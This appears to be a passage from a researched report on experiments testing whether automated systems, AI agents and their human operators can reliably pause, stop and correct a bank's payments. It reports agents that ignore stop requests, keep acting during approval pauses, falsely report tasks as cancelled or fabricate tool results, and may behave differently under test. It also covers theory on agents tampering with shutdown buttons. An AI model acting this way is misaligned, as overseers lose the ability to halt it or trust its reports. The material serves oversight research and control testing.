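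The bank should test whether the control channel rejects unauthorised commands. The test software can send commands without credentials, commands with the credentials of a manager who left last month, or exact copies of genuine commands from last week. Xu ran a similar test with invalid or outdated authority. Software that acted without checking carried out all 100 unauthorised actions, while software that checked first carried out none and was no slower. The bank should include genuine commands in the same test, because otherwise a channel that rejects every command would pass. It should also set the strictest limit for forged resume commands, which could restart a fraud that staff had just halted.

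A connection can fail before a command arrives, or after it arrives but before the operator sees a confirmation. In the second case, the operator will probably press the button again. If one button both pauses and resumes payments, the second press restarts them. Separate buttons avoid this, as long as repeating the pause command has no further effect.

If the control room loses its connection completely, the bank has to choose between letting the system keep running and having it pause automatically. An automatic pause after 30 seconds would still let up to 1,200 payments go out first, and would let anyone who can cut the connection halt the bank's payments. The test can show whether the system does what the bank chose, but not which choice is better.

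Overload is dangerous mainly when commands wait in the same queue as payments. If 6,000 payments are ahead of a pause command and the system handles 100 a second, the command waits a minute. The bank should therefore repeat the pause test at twice its peak rate, the level set in the European trading rules. At 100 payments a second, a pause that took the full three seconds could let 300 payments through.

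### Stop tests on AI agents

An agent can have several actions under way at once, so stopping one doesn't necessarily stop the rest. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this in six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five of them have an approval gate, which pauses the agent until a person approves an action. When Khan put a gated action and a second action in the same step, the second action went ahead during the pause in all five frameworks. If the bank's agent planned a refund and a supplier payment together, a manager who paused the agent to look at the refund might find that the supplier payment had already gone.

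Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows on one of the frameworks, LangGraph, and found that the pause blocked actions only from the next step on. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the gate took effect during the pause, but none of the 331 scheduled for later steps did, nor any of the 363 that depended on the approval. It is less clear how often this matters in practice. When live models ran the frameworks, a same-step action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not appear.

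The four requirements that Khan used would make good pass conditions for an agent:

- No action that needs approval takes effect between the pause and the decision.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- After a resume, each action takes effect at most once.
- Once the operator has seen that the agent has stopped, no further action takes effect.

Khan's remedy requires every action to pass through a gate outside the framework. The gate prevented every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change but, like any such gate, it cannot stop actions that bypass it.

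The last requirement is easy to fail without noticing. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) tested his own harness, the program that turns a model's replies into actions, by pressing stop four seconds into a 30-second command. In all three runs, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and had its full effect. Because Joshi was testing his own harness, the result shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is.

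Joshi recommends testing the stop at every phase of the work: before a request goes out, during the model's reply, while an approval is pending, while a tool is running, and while the program waits to retry. For the bank, the equivalent phases would be before the model scores a payment, between the score and the release, while the payment is in the queue, while it is on the network, and during a retry. Joshi repeats the test thirty times in the phases where timing matters most, which seems wise because one of his stop tests failed once in ten runs and he never found out why.

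An agent's actions can still take effect after several signs suggest that it was stopped successfully. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that places a message in another company's queue before its operator shuts it down. The operator gets confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's credentials and sees its process exit, but the other company's system can still act on the message. In a small set of scripted tests, cancelling the task or withdrawing the agent's authority did not prevent such late actions unless the receiving system had also put up a barrier against them.

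Zhu and Wang propose three verdicts: stopped, not stopped and indeterminate. A timeout never changes an indeterminate verdict to stopped. This matches ISO/IEC's treatment of uncertain states as unsafe, and the bank should use the same three verdicts when another party owns part of a payment's route.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, compared stop requests sent to the model as text with enforcement by the surrounding software. Across six models, agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials when asked, and in all 120 when the software ended the agent's loop as soon as the halt message appeared. Munirathinam points out that the second result follows from the design. It also concerns whether the agent starts anything new, so it is weak evidence about actions already under way. Khan and Joshi found failures in stopping such actions.

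Assessors also need to compare a stop rate with trials in which nobody gives the command, or they could credit the command with stops that would have happened anyway. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tested signals that outsiders embed in an agent's surroundings to halt it, and reports success rates of 98.11% (about one failure in 50) and 82.76% for one method on two different agents. But with no signal, agents running on GPT-5.2 completed only 37.8% of the malicious tasks, because the model itself often refused.

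An agent's own account is poor evidence in any of these tests. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents sometimes made up results even when a tool had returned an error. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, ran five agents through 120 scenarios with faulty tools. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. When agents failed, they usually used a wrong result confidently, without reporting a problem. An agent that reports "all payments cancelled" may therefore be repeating a tool's false reply or inventing one. The network's record can show which payments it cancelled.

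### Resuming without repeating payments

When a system crashes just after sending a payment, its log may not show whether the payment went out. The system could then pay twice by resending it or fail to pay at all by moving on. Xu created this situation by crashing agent software at chosen moments and replaying requests. Three simple versions of the software each repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases. A full version, which gave every action a permanent identifier that the receiving system checked, did not repeat any actions.

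In a follow-up experiment in which replies were lost or late, the simple versions repeated every attempt to add an alert or update a ticket. They never repeated a change to a case's status, because the receiving system accepted the change only if the case still had the expected earlier status. A payment is more like adding an alert, since sending the same instruction twice can move the money twice. The bank should therefore number its payments and ask the network to reject any payment whose number it has already received.

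Software that avoids duplicate changes after a crash can still leave staff not knowing what happened. Xu switched off the step in which the software checks with the receiving system after a crash. The software made no duplicate changes, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 cases. The bank's resume test should therefore count payments whose outcome nobody can determine, as well as those sent twice or never.

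The full version of these protections handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When Xu made the storage for its records fail, the full version also left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it did not mark an action as complete without evidence. For a bank, a payment that waits for a person to check it is usually better than one that goes out twice, but the bank then needs someone available to check it.

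### How many successful trials are enough

The calculation for the bank's 12 drills works for any number of trials without a failure. If n independent trials all have the same probability of failure, p, the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of n successes in a row falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 successes in 20 trials, p is 0.139. The bank can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, only that its pause fails less than about 14% of the time. To find the number of trials needed for a given limit, one solves the same equation for n:

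n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

If n trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. At two minutes per trial, 299 trials take about ten hours and 2,995 take about 100. Both are feasible on a copy of the system but not on the live one. The right target failure rate depends on how often staff use the function. If they intervene ten times a month, a failure rate of 1% means slightly more than one failed intervention a year.

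A test plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials to rule out a failure rate of 1%, and the bank must choose that plan before testing starts. If its pause fails on trial 250 and the bank fixes nothing, it can't start again and report only the next 299 trials.

Showing that a control fails takes far fewer trials. Joshi's three failures in three runs are enough to conclude, at the same confidence and under the same assumptions, that the failure rate is above 37%. This is a good reason to start with a few difficult tests, which can expose a bad stop function before anyone spends ten hours on easy ones.

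The assumption of independence is often false for software. If the bank repeats an identical test 299 times on a quiet system, it may learn little more than it did from the first. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, but the trials reused 24 constructed cases, and he warns against treating the repetitions as hundreds of independent cases. The bank should vary the load, the type of payment, the fault and the timing of the command from trial to trial.

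If all 299 trials succeed but only 15 of them involve overload, the upper limit on the failure rate is 18% for overload alone, even though it is 1% for the whole mixture. Staff are most likely to need the pause during an overload, so the bank should run 299 trials under that condition alone.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A test script always has permission to press the stop button, and it presses it at the right moment. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reviewed 1,213 recorded incidents, and in 632 of them a stop was possible but absent. Of those, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. More successful functional tests would not have supplied the authority. A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

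### Changes that can void a result

Test results go out of date as the system changes, just as records of past pauses do. Retraining the fraud model can change the result of a pause test even if it leaves the external pause switch untouched, because a new model that blocks fewer payments releases more each second, so more are in flight when the pause comes. The rollback result goes out of date even more easily, because each update changes the version being replaced and may introduce a data format that the old version cannot read.

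Whether an agent obeys a stop command sent as text can depend heavily on the model it runs on. Munirathinam gave agents a routine server check and told them to halt partway through. An agent running on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, stopped in none of 20 trials, while one running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same set-up stopped in 16 of 20. A bank that had tested its agent with Gemini and then switched to GPT-4o mini would have lost its stop function, even if its own code had stayed the same.

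Upgrading to a more capable model does not necessarily preserve or improve how an agent copes with faults. Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, injected tool faults into agents built on a smaller and a larger version of the same model. Average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. They measured task performance, not whether the agents obeyed commands.

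Changes to the software around the model can matter just as much. Khan found that in three of the frameworks, cancelling an agent reliably stopped a tool that ran in the program's main loop. When the same tool ran on a separate thread, which the framework could not interrupt, its action took effect after the cancellation. An engineer might move a tool to its own thread to make the agent faster, without realizing that cancelling the agent may no longer stop the tool.

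The problem never goes away in systems that use continual learning, meaning they keep updating their models while they run. ISO/IEC has separate controllability requirements for such systems. If the fraud model changes every night, 299 trials spread over a month cover about 30 models, and the formula assumes a single failure rate p that may not exist. The tests can also affect the model. If the system treats held payments as examples of suspected fraud, it could learn from a test pause to block legitimate customers. The bank should keep test data out of training, freeze the version it is testing, and put as much of the stop function as possible outside the part that learns.

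Because software can run the trials, the bank can repeat all 299 overnight before it changes the agent's model, the queues, the permissions or the link to the payment network. If an urgent security fix cannot wait that long, the bank can run 20 trials in 40 minutes. These would probably reveal a pause that the fix had broken outright, but they could easily miss one that now fails 5% of the time, so the bank would still have to run the full set the following night.

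## Experiments with human operators

Unlike a test script, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, decide to pause the system, and find the button. If this takes 20 seconds at 40 payments a second, 800 payments go out before the operator gives the command. If the system then takes three seconds to pause, only another 120 go out. Measuring the operator's delay requires trials with people, which the car industry has long run because its engineers have to grade controllability.

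### How carmakers grade controllability

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. As *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, it treats controllability as a matter of whether the "timely reactions of the driver" can avoid a particular harm. Engineers consider one hazardous event at a time, such as a steering fault on a fast bend, and put it in one of four classes:

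| Class | Description | Share of drivers expected to avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

A higher number means less control. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the driver as average, with standard training and fit to drive.

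The controllability class affects how much safety engineering the carmaker has to do. Engineers also grade the event's severity, up to S3, and drivers' exposure to it, up to E4. An event with the top grade in all three scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 and gets the strictest of four safety levels. If the carmaker can show that the event is C2 rather than C3, the sum drops to 9 and the requirements become less strict, which gives carmakers a reason to overestimate how well drivers can control the event.

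The standard's guidance on driver trials accepts 20 valid runs per scenario, all successful, as support for C2. By the same calculation as for 20 successful pauses, this shows with 95% confidence that at least about 85% of drivers can avoid the harm. That is below the 90% in the definition of C2, and showing 90% would take 29 drivers without a failure. C1 would take 299, and the standard says such a trial may not be feasible. The runs have to come from different drivers, because 20 successes by one alert driver are little evidence about the others.

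All four classes assume that the driver is paying attention. At automation level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may do something else until the car prompts them to take over. The 2018 paper predicts that most events will move to C3 from this level up, because the person in the car may be unable to control it. *Re-imagining ISO 26262* proposes grading the system's fallback capability instead of the driver's reaction. The same problem arises with the bank's fraud system, since nobody watches each payment.

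### How long drivers take to resume control

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is urgent. The researchers put 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator built from a Jaguar, which drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. Every 30 to 45 seconds, an icon and a recorded voice prompted the driver to resume control or hand it back. Participants watched only the road on one drive and read a copy of *National Geographic* on another. The researchers told participants to comply only when they felt safe.

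Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reports a median time to resume control of 4.57 seconds without the magazine and 6.06 seconds with it. Individual times ranged from just under two seconds to 25.75 seconds, and the slowest was from a driver without the magazine. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) quotes Stanton's advice that designers should accommodate the full range of times, not just the mean or median.

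Urgent situations produce much shorter times. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average of the studies' 520 mean times was 2.72 seconds, but the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. They also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of what causes the differences:

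| Condition | Average change in mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| A long time available, compared with a short one | +1.35 s |
| A device in the driver's hand | +1.33 s |
| First take-over, compared with the second | +1.00 s |
| No request to take over, only the event itself | +0.58 s |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |

Drivers took about 1.4 seconds longer to respond to a request they could only see than to one they could hear or feel, though few studies tested this. Age had no consistent effect.

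The first row of the table suggests that drivers partly choose their take-over time. Drivers with more time use it to check their mirrors and adjust their seat, so Eriksson and Stanton's figures probably overstate how long the same people would need in an emergency. The 2.72 seconds is probably too low because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, some drivers never reacted and the reported averages leave them out. Leaving them out is the same mistake as ignoring a pause that never takes effect. Zhang and colleagues also warn that crashes depend on the slowest responses, that a fast response can be a bad one, and that nearly all the studies took place in simulators.

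A driver who has touched the wheel still has to understand the situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, therefore treat the time a driver should get as the sum of the take-over time and a buffer. In the studies they could compare, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended times left another 6.00 seconds as a buffer. The recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds in total. Seven seconds, a common choice in experiments, may be too short for many drivers. A very early request can also do harm, because drivers may take it for a false alarm.

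### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. To return control to the driver, the system issues a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand, though it may begin at once after a severe failure. The text that MarkLines reproduces also lets the driver override the system at any time and requires the car's own screens to stop showing films or other distractions as soon as the demand appears.

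Ten seconds is longer than both of Eriksson and Stanton's medians and is in the middle of the range that Liang and colleagues found, but it would not have been enough for the slowest drivers in the simulator. Under the regulation, the car stops if they do not take over. Switching off the screens is sensible but does not stop drivers from using a phone, and handheld devices caused one of the longest delays in the meta-analysis.

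Amendments in 2022 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). In ten seconds, a car covers about 170 metres at the original limit of 60 km/h and 360 at the new one, so it has to detect a problem from much farther away to give the driver the same time. The bank would have a similar problem if its system began to release twice as many payments a second.

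On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need a safety management system and a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. A companion proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for simulated, track and real-world tests, and for monitoring once vehicles are on the road. The manufacturer has to show that the system can perform the entire driving task, so the safety case no longer depends on how quickly an occupant could take over.

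Separate UN rules, published on EUR-Lex, cover systems that only assist the driver and leave responsibility with the driver. A carmaker therefore has to decide whether its safety argument depends on a person, and produce evidence to match. The bank should make the same decision about each of its alarms.

### Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

Unlike drivers in take-over studies, who usually get a warning, people who review an AI agent's work often get none, and the work may look finished and correct. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Looks Fine to Me* by giving 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told all participants that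 the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced a test that could have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. An assessor therefore learns little from an operator's stated confidence.

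Records of a reviewer's activity may not help much either. Participants who caught a silent defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. They also took nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although they must have spent some of that time repairing the defect. A bank that judged its reviewers by clicks per hour might therefore reward those who miss defects.

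A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, an assessor who tests the bank's staff the morning after a real incident will probably find them more careful than usual.

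A better display does not necessarily help people catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. In the first study, the agent and its user together got the cost of aquarium passes wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. One participant who was ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket held two.

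For the third study, the researchers designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before that the agent was right. These figures are rough because there were only 12 participants. In an earlier study in the series, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had been reasonable, which may explain the misplaced confidence. A fluent account of why the bank's agent made a payment could have the same effect on the person approving it.

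### Approval by habit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring, a related bias, makes people more likely to agree with a system if they see its decision before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists both as obstacles to overseeing agents, along with approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated approval prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

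*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. The approval process contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent ran with automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the action would do, for example because it showed only the name of a script. Some reports fall into both groups. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often approval prompts work, but they do show that a system designed to ask for approval may be used without that check.

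According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to provoke it deliberately. For example, an attacker could send a bank's reviewer many harmless requests and then a fraudulent one, which the tired reviewer might approve.

Telling people about these biases is unlikely to be enough. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. But one of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment already knew he was not checking properly, and called it "more of a discipline problem."

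### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued, more radically, that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising faulty systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm with known flaws, point to the official who reviews its decisions, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Similarly, if the bank's model kept blocking legitimate wages, the bank could hire a reviewer instead of fixing the model.

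One reply is that training, limits on workload and better interfaces can improve oversight. The evidence for training is encouraging. Participants caught 28% of silent defects before Dissanayake and colleagues showed them the results of their first three tasks, and 51% afterwards. Practice may explain part of this improvement, as there was no comparison group without feedback. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend preparing and training drivers over inventing new kinds of warning. Knowledge of the work seems to matter too. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, whereas experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

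The case for better interfaces is weaker, because the improved interface in the web-browsing study saved time but did not improve accuracy. Support for workload limits comes more from the file-damage reports and common sense than from controlled trials.

People can get better at oversight, but even after feedback the programmers missed about half of the silent defects. Green's criticism applies fully to a policy that requires a human reviewer but never measures what the reviewer catches, and much less to one that requires the measurement. Green proposes that an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and experiments with operators are the obvious way to get that evidence.

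### From one car to many payments

Some of the findings on drivers should carry over to the bank's staff. Response times will probably vary widely, with a few very slow ones. An audible alarm should work better than a light on a screen, and staff should respond faster to their second incident than to their first. The actual numbers will not carry over, because a driver who gets a request knows roughly what to do, while a duty manager who hears an alarm may have to work out whether a surge in payments is fraud or normal payday activity.

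A response is also less useful the longer it takes. If a manager responded as fast as the median driver who was reading in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, 240 payments would go out in the meantime. If he took as long as the slowest driver, about 1,030 would. Cutting the system's own pause time from three seconds to half a second would prevent 100 payments. Once the system takes only a few seconds to pause, the bank gains more from helping its slowest managers respond sooner than from making the software faster.

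With agents, the number of decisions can be a bigger problem than their speed. Suppose one supervisor oversees 20 agents, each of which asks for approval 12 times an hour. The supervisor then receives 240 requests an hour and has at most 15 seconds for each. If a proper check takes a minute, the supervisor can oversee only five agents. The bank could add supervisors or require approval only for irreversible actions. The second option is cheaper and might also reduce approval fatigue, but someone has to identify those actions correctly.

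Unlike a driver, who can look up and see the road, a person supervising an agent often sees only what the agent reports, and that report can be wrong, as it was with the food order. Trials should therefore include some in which the agent's summary is false but the true state is available elsewhere, such as in the payment network's record.

### Trials a standard could require

A standard could start by requiring representative operators. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) tested 24 students and researchers, aged 23 to 36, at a Dutch university, and acknowledges that the uniformity of the group limits how far the results generalise. The bank would have a worse version of this problem if it tested the engineers who built its pause function. The trial should test the people who work the shifts, including the night shift and the newest recruits.

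The trials should also come as a surprise. In the take-over experiment *Highly automated driving*, participants practised switching the automation on and off before the main drive and knew what a request would look like. This is reasonable in research, but people take over about one second faster the second time than the first, and operators can't rehearse just before a real fault. The bank can tell staff that unannounced trials take place without telling them when. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of imaginary weapons among the real X-rays that baggage screeners check. The bank could insert suspicious payments between its own accounts, with a colleague ready to cancel them if nobody reacts.

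For a realistic workload, the trial should run during an ordinary shift, with the usual number of alarms, calls and approval requests. Timing should start when the fault begins, not when somebody notices it. Some trials should contain no fault, because otherwise a manager who pauses payments at every minor irregularity would get a perfect score while delaying thousands of legitimate payments.

The pass mark could follow the form of the ISO 26262 classes and state what share of operators must reach the safe state in time. This is hard to prove with a small team. If the bank has 12 duty managers and all of them succeed, the result is no stronger evidence than its 12 successful drills, and repeating the trial with the same people would not enlarge the sample.

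The bank can partly make up for this uncertainty as Regulation 157 does, by deciding what happens when nobody responds. For example, if no manager acknowledges a fraud alarm within ten seconds, the system could hold payments to new accounts until one does. Every false alarm that staff missed would delay some honest customers, but the system would no longer keep running until morning because a manager was asleep or away from the desk.

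## Experiments on whether models accept steering, correction and shutdown

A duty manager who notices fraud in time may still depend on the model to obey a stop order, because the order can reach an agent as text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that AI systems can now use tools, write and run code, and work with other agents, and that people need to be able to intervene when a system does something unintended. The bank's fraud model can only return a score, but an agent with wide permissions on the bank's computers could change the software that is supposed to stop it.

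*The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output can't resist anything by itself, because it takes effect only when a program executes it. The bank can therefore limit the damage from a disobedient model with a gate outside the model, but it has to rely on the model wherever the gate doesn't cover a route.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. In their model, a robot's objective is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, announce its plan and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off.

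Suppose the bank's agent is considering a batch of refunds and estimates a 60% chance that they are right. The refunds are worth 10 to the bank if they are right and cost it 10 if they are wrong. The staff know whether the refunds are right and will stop the agent if they are not.

| The agent's choice | Refunds right (60%) | Refunds wrong (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
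| Wait for the staff | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than the next best choice. For staff who always decide correctly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the gain from waiting as

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}.

U is the value of the action to the people in charge, P is the probability the agent assigns, and E is the average it expects. The first term is the expected benefit when the refunds are right (0.6 × 10 = 6), and the second is the expected harm when they are wrong (0.4 × 10 = 4). The gain is the smaller of the two, which is 4 here. If the agent is certain that the refunds are right, or certain that they are wrong, one term is zero and so is the gain.

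The staff's decision has to carry information. If they pressed the button at random, the agent would learn nothing from a press and would usually do better by ignoring them. Staff who are right most of the time fall somewhere in between. In the next table, they make the wrong decision on 10% of occasions:

| Agent's confidence that the refunds are right | Gain from waiting, staff always right | Gain from waiting, staff wrong 10% of the time |
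|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 |

In this example, an agent that leans towards issuing the refunds gains by waiting only if the staff make mistakes less often than it expects to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, but the pattern is similar. For example, they say that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

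This result is mixed for the bank. The agent's reason to defer comes from its own doubt, so it has little reason to defer when it is confident, even if it is wrong. The game also assumes that the designers have made the agent care about what the staff want. Developers of language models don't write such an objective into them. They train the models on text and feedback, and only experiments can show how closely the resulting models resemble Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot.

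### Learning from interruptions

The off-switch game involves a single decision, but a system that keeps learning may learn from its interruptions. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or get a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot may then learn that outdoor work brings little reward and stay inside even on dry days.

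"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do, so that it ends up with the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. The paper proves that Q-learning, a common learning method, already has this property as long as the agent still explores enough, and that another method, Sarsa, needs only a small change.

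Q-learning and Sarsa both judge an action by its immediate reward plus an estimate of later reward. Q-learning bases that estimate on the best action available next, whereas Sarsa bases it on the action the agent actually takes. If the best next action is worth 10 and an interruption forces one worth 2, Q-learning still uses 10, but Sarsa uses 2, so a Sarsa agent gradually learns to avoid places where people interrupt it.

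The bank would have a similar problem if its fraud model learned from payments held during a pause. Safe interruptibility would address that, but it wouldn't make an agent obey. Orseau and Armstrong assume that an interruption overrides the agent's action, so the agent cannot refuse.

### A theorem about shutdown buttons

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a later result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley on the limits of designing agents that accept shutdown. The result concerns an agent that knows somebody may press a button that shuts it down. The agent can leave the button alone, or make a press less or more likely.

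Suppose an agent values carrying on at 10 and being shut down at 4, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 to the agent. If it can cut the chance of a press to 10%, interfering is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. If the agent valued shutdown more than carrying on, it would try to get somebody to press the button. A theorem Thornley published in 2024 uses preferences instead of numbers. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers one outcome to the other will reliably try to influence whether the button is pressed.

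Most of the assumptions are standard in decision theory, such as transitive preferences (if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). The least familiar is that the agent cares only about the results of its actions, not about whether it tampered with the button. A designer could try to break that assumption by making the agent averse to the act of tampering.

Thorstad doubts that the theorem shows shutdown to be difficult in general. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when asked. An agent's preferences may likewise change once someone gives it an order. This seems to be what the bank wants from its agent, which should prefer to finish the refunds until a manager tells it to stop. The theorem does show that competence at the task won't produce this disposition by itself, so someone has to build it in. Thorstad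 argues that some of the proposed ways of doing so would make agents considerably less useful.

### Steering what a model writes

Researchers have also borrowed concepts from control theory to study whether a user can steer a model's output. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Aman Bhargava and colleagues searched for short prompts that would make a model produce a chosen next token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. With prompts of at most ten tokens, they could get the true next token of a Wikipedia passage more than 97% of the time. The models they tested are now several generations old. An automated search found the prompts, so the result shows that such prompts exist, though an ordinary user might never think of them.

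In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), from Apple and two universities, developed a more general test. They treat a conversation as a control process in which the user's messages are the inputs. An output is reachable from a given opening if some sequence of inputs leads to it. A model is controllable over a set of outputs if all of them are reachable from every opening. Because nobody can try every opening, they also define a weaker version, in which the outputs must be reachable from only a large share of openings, such as 90%.

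The test works by sampling. Suppose the possible outputs fall into N categories, and the tester wants to find every category that turns up with probability p or more when inputs come from a chosen distribution. The chance of missing any of them is at most δ if the number of samples m satisfies

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)).

With one category and δ = 0.05, the second term is the formula for the number of pause tests the bank needed. δ is divided by N because each extra category is another one the tester could miss. A similar formula gives the number of openings.

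For example, the bank might want its chatbot to write at any of ten levels of formality. To find every level that appears at least 5% of the time, with δ = 0.0005 for each opening, it needs 194 samples per opening. To cover 90% of openings with a reasonable margin of error, it needs about 51 openings, or 9,894 samples in all, for an overall confidence of about 93%. The bank does not need to know how the model works, so it could apply the method to a model it rents from a supplier.

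Cheng and colleagues tested whether users could control the formality of three small language models over five rounds of feedback. When the user only asked for a level of formality, none of the models was fully controllable. When the request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach every level from at least 90% of openings, with 95% confidence, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Feedback sometimes made the models overshoot, even though it stated both the requested level and the level the model had just produced.

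Other tasks gave very different results. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and text of a chosen length. Image generators did worse. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects, the best one had a median error of about 3.5 objects, and the generators had even more trouble putting an object in a chosen part of the picture. Larger language models were generally more controllable, but a 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random answers would miss by about 0.33.

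That last result shows why a user may have little control over an output even when the model can reach it. A model may produce every level of formality at some point and still rarely produce the one requested. This difference would be serious if an assessor applied the test to stop orders. With p set at 5%, an agent that halted on one order in ten would count as able to reach the stopped state, but the bank needs to know what share of orders the agent obeys.

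The guarantee also covers only the inputs, openings and measuring tool that the tester chose. For example, if a bank tested its chatbot only with polite customers, the guarantee would not cover angry ones.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

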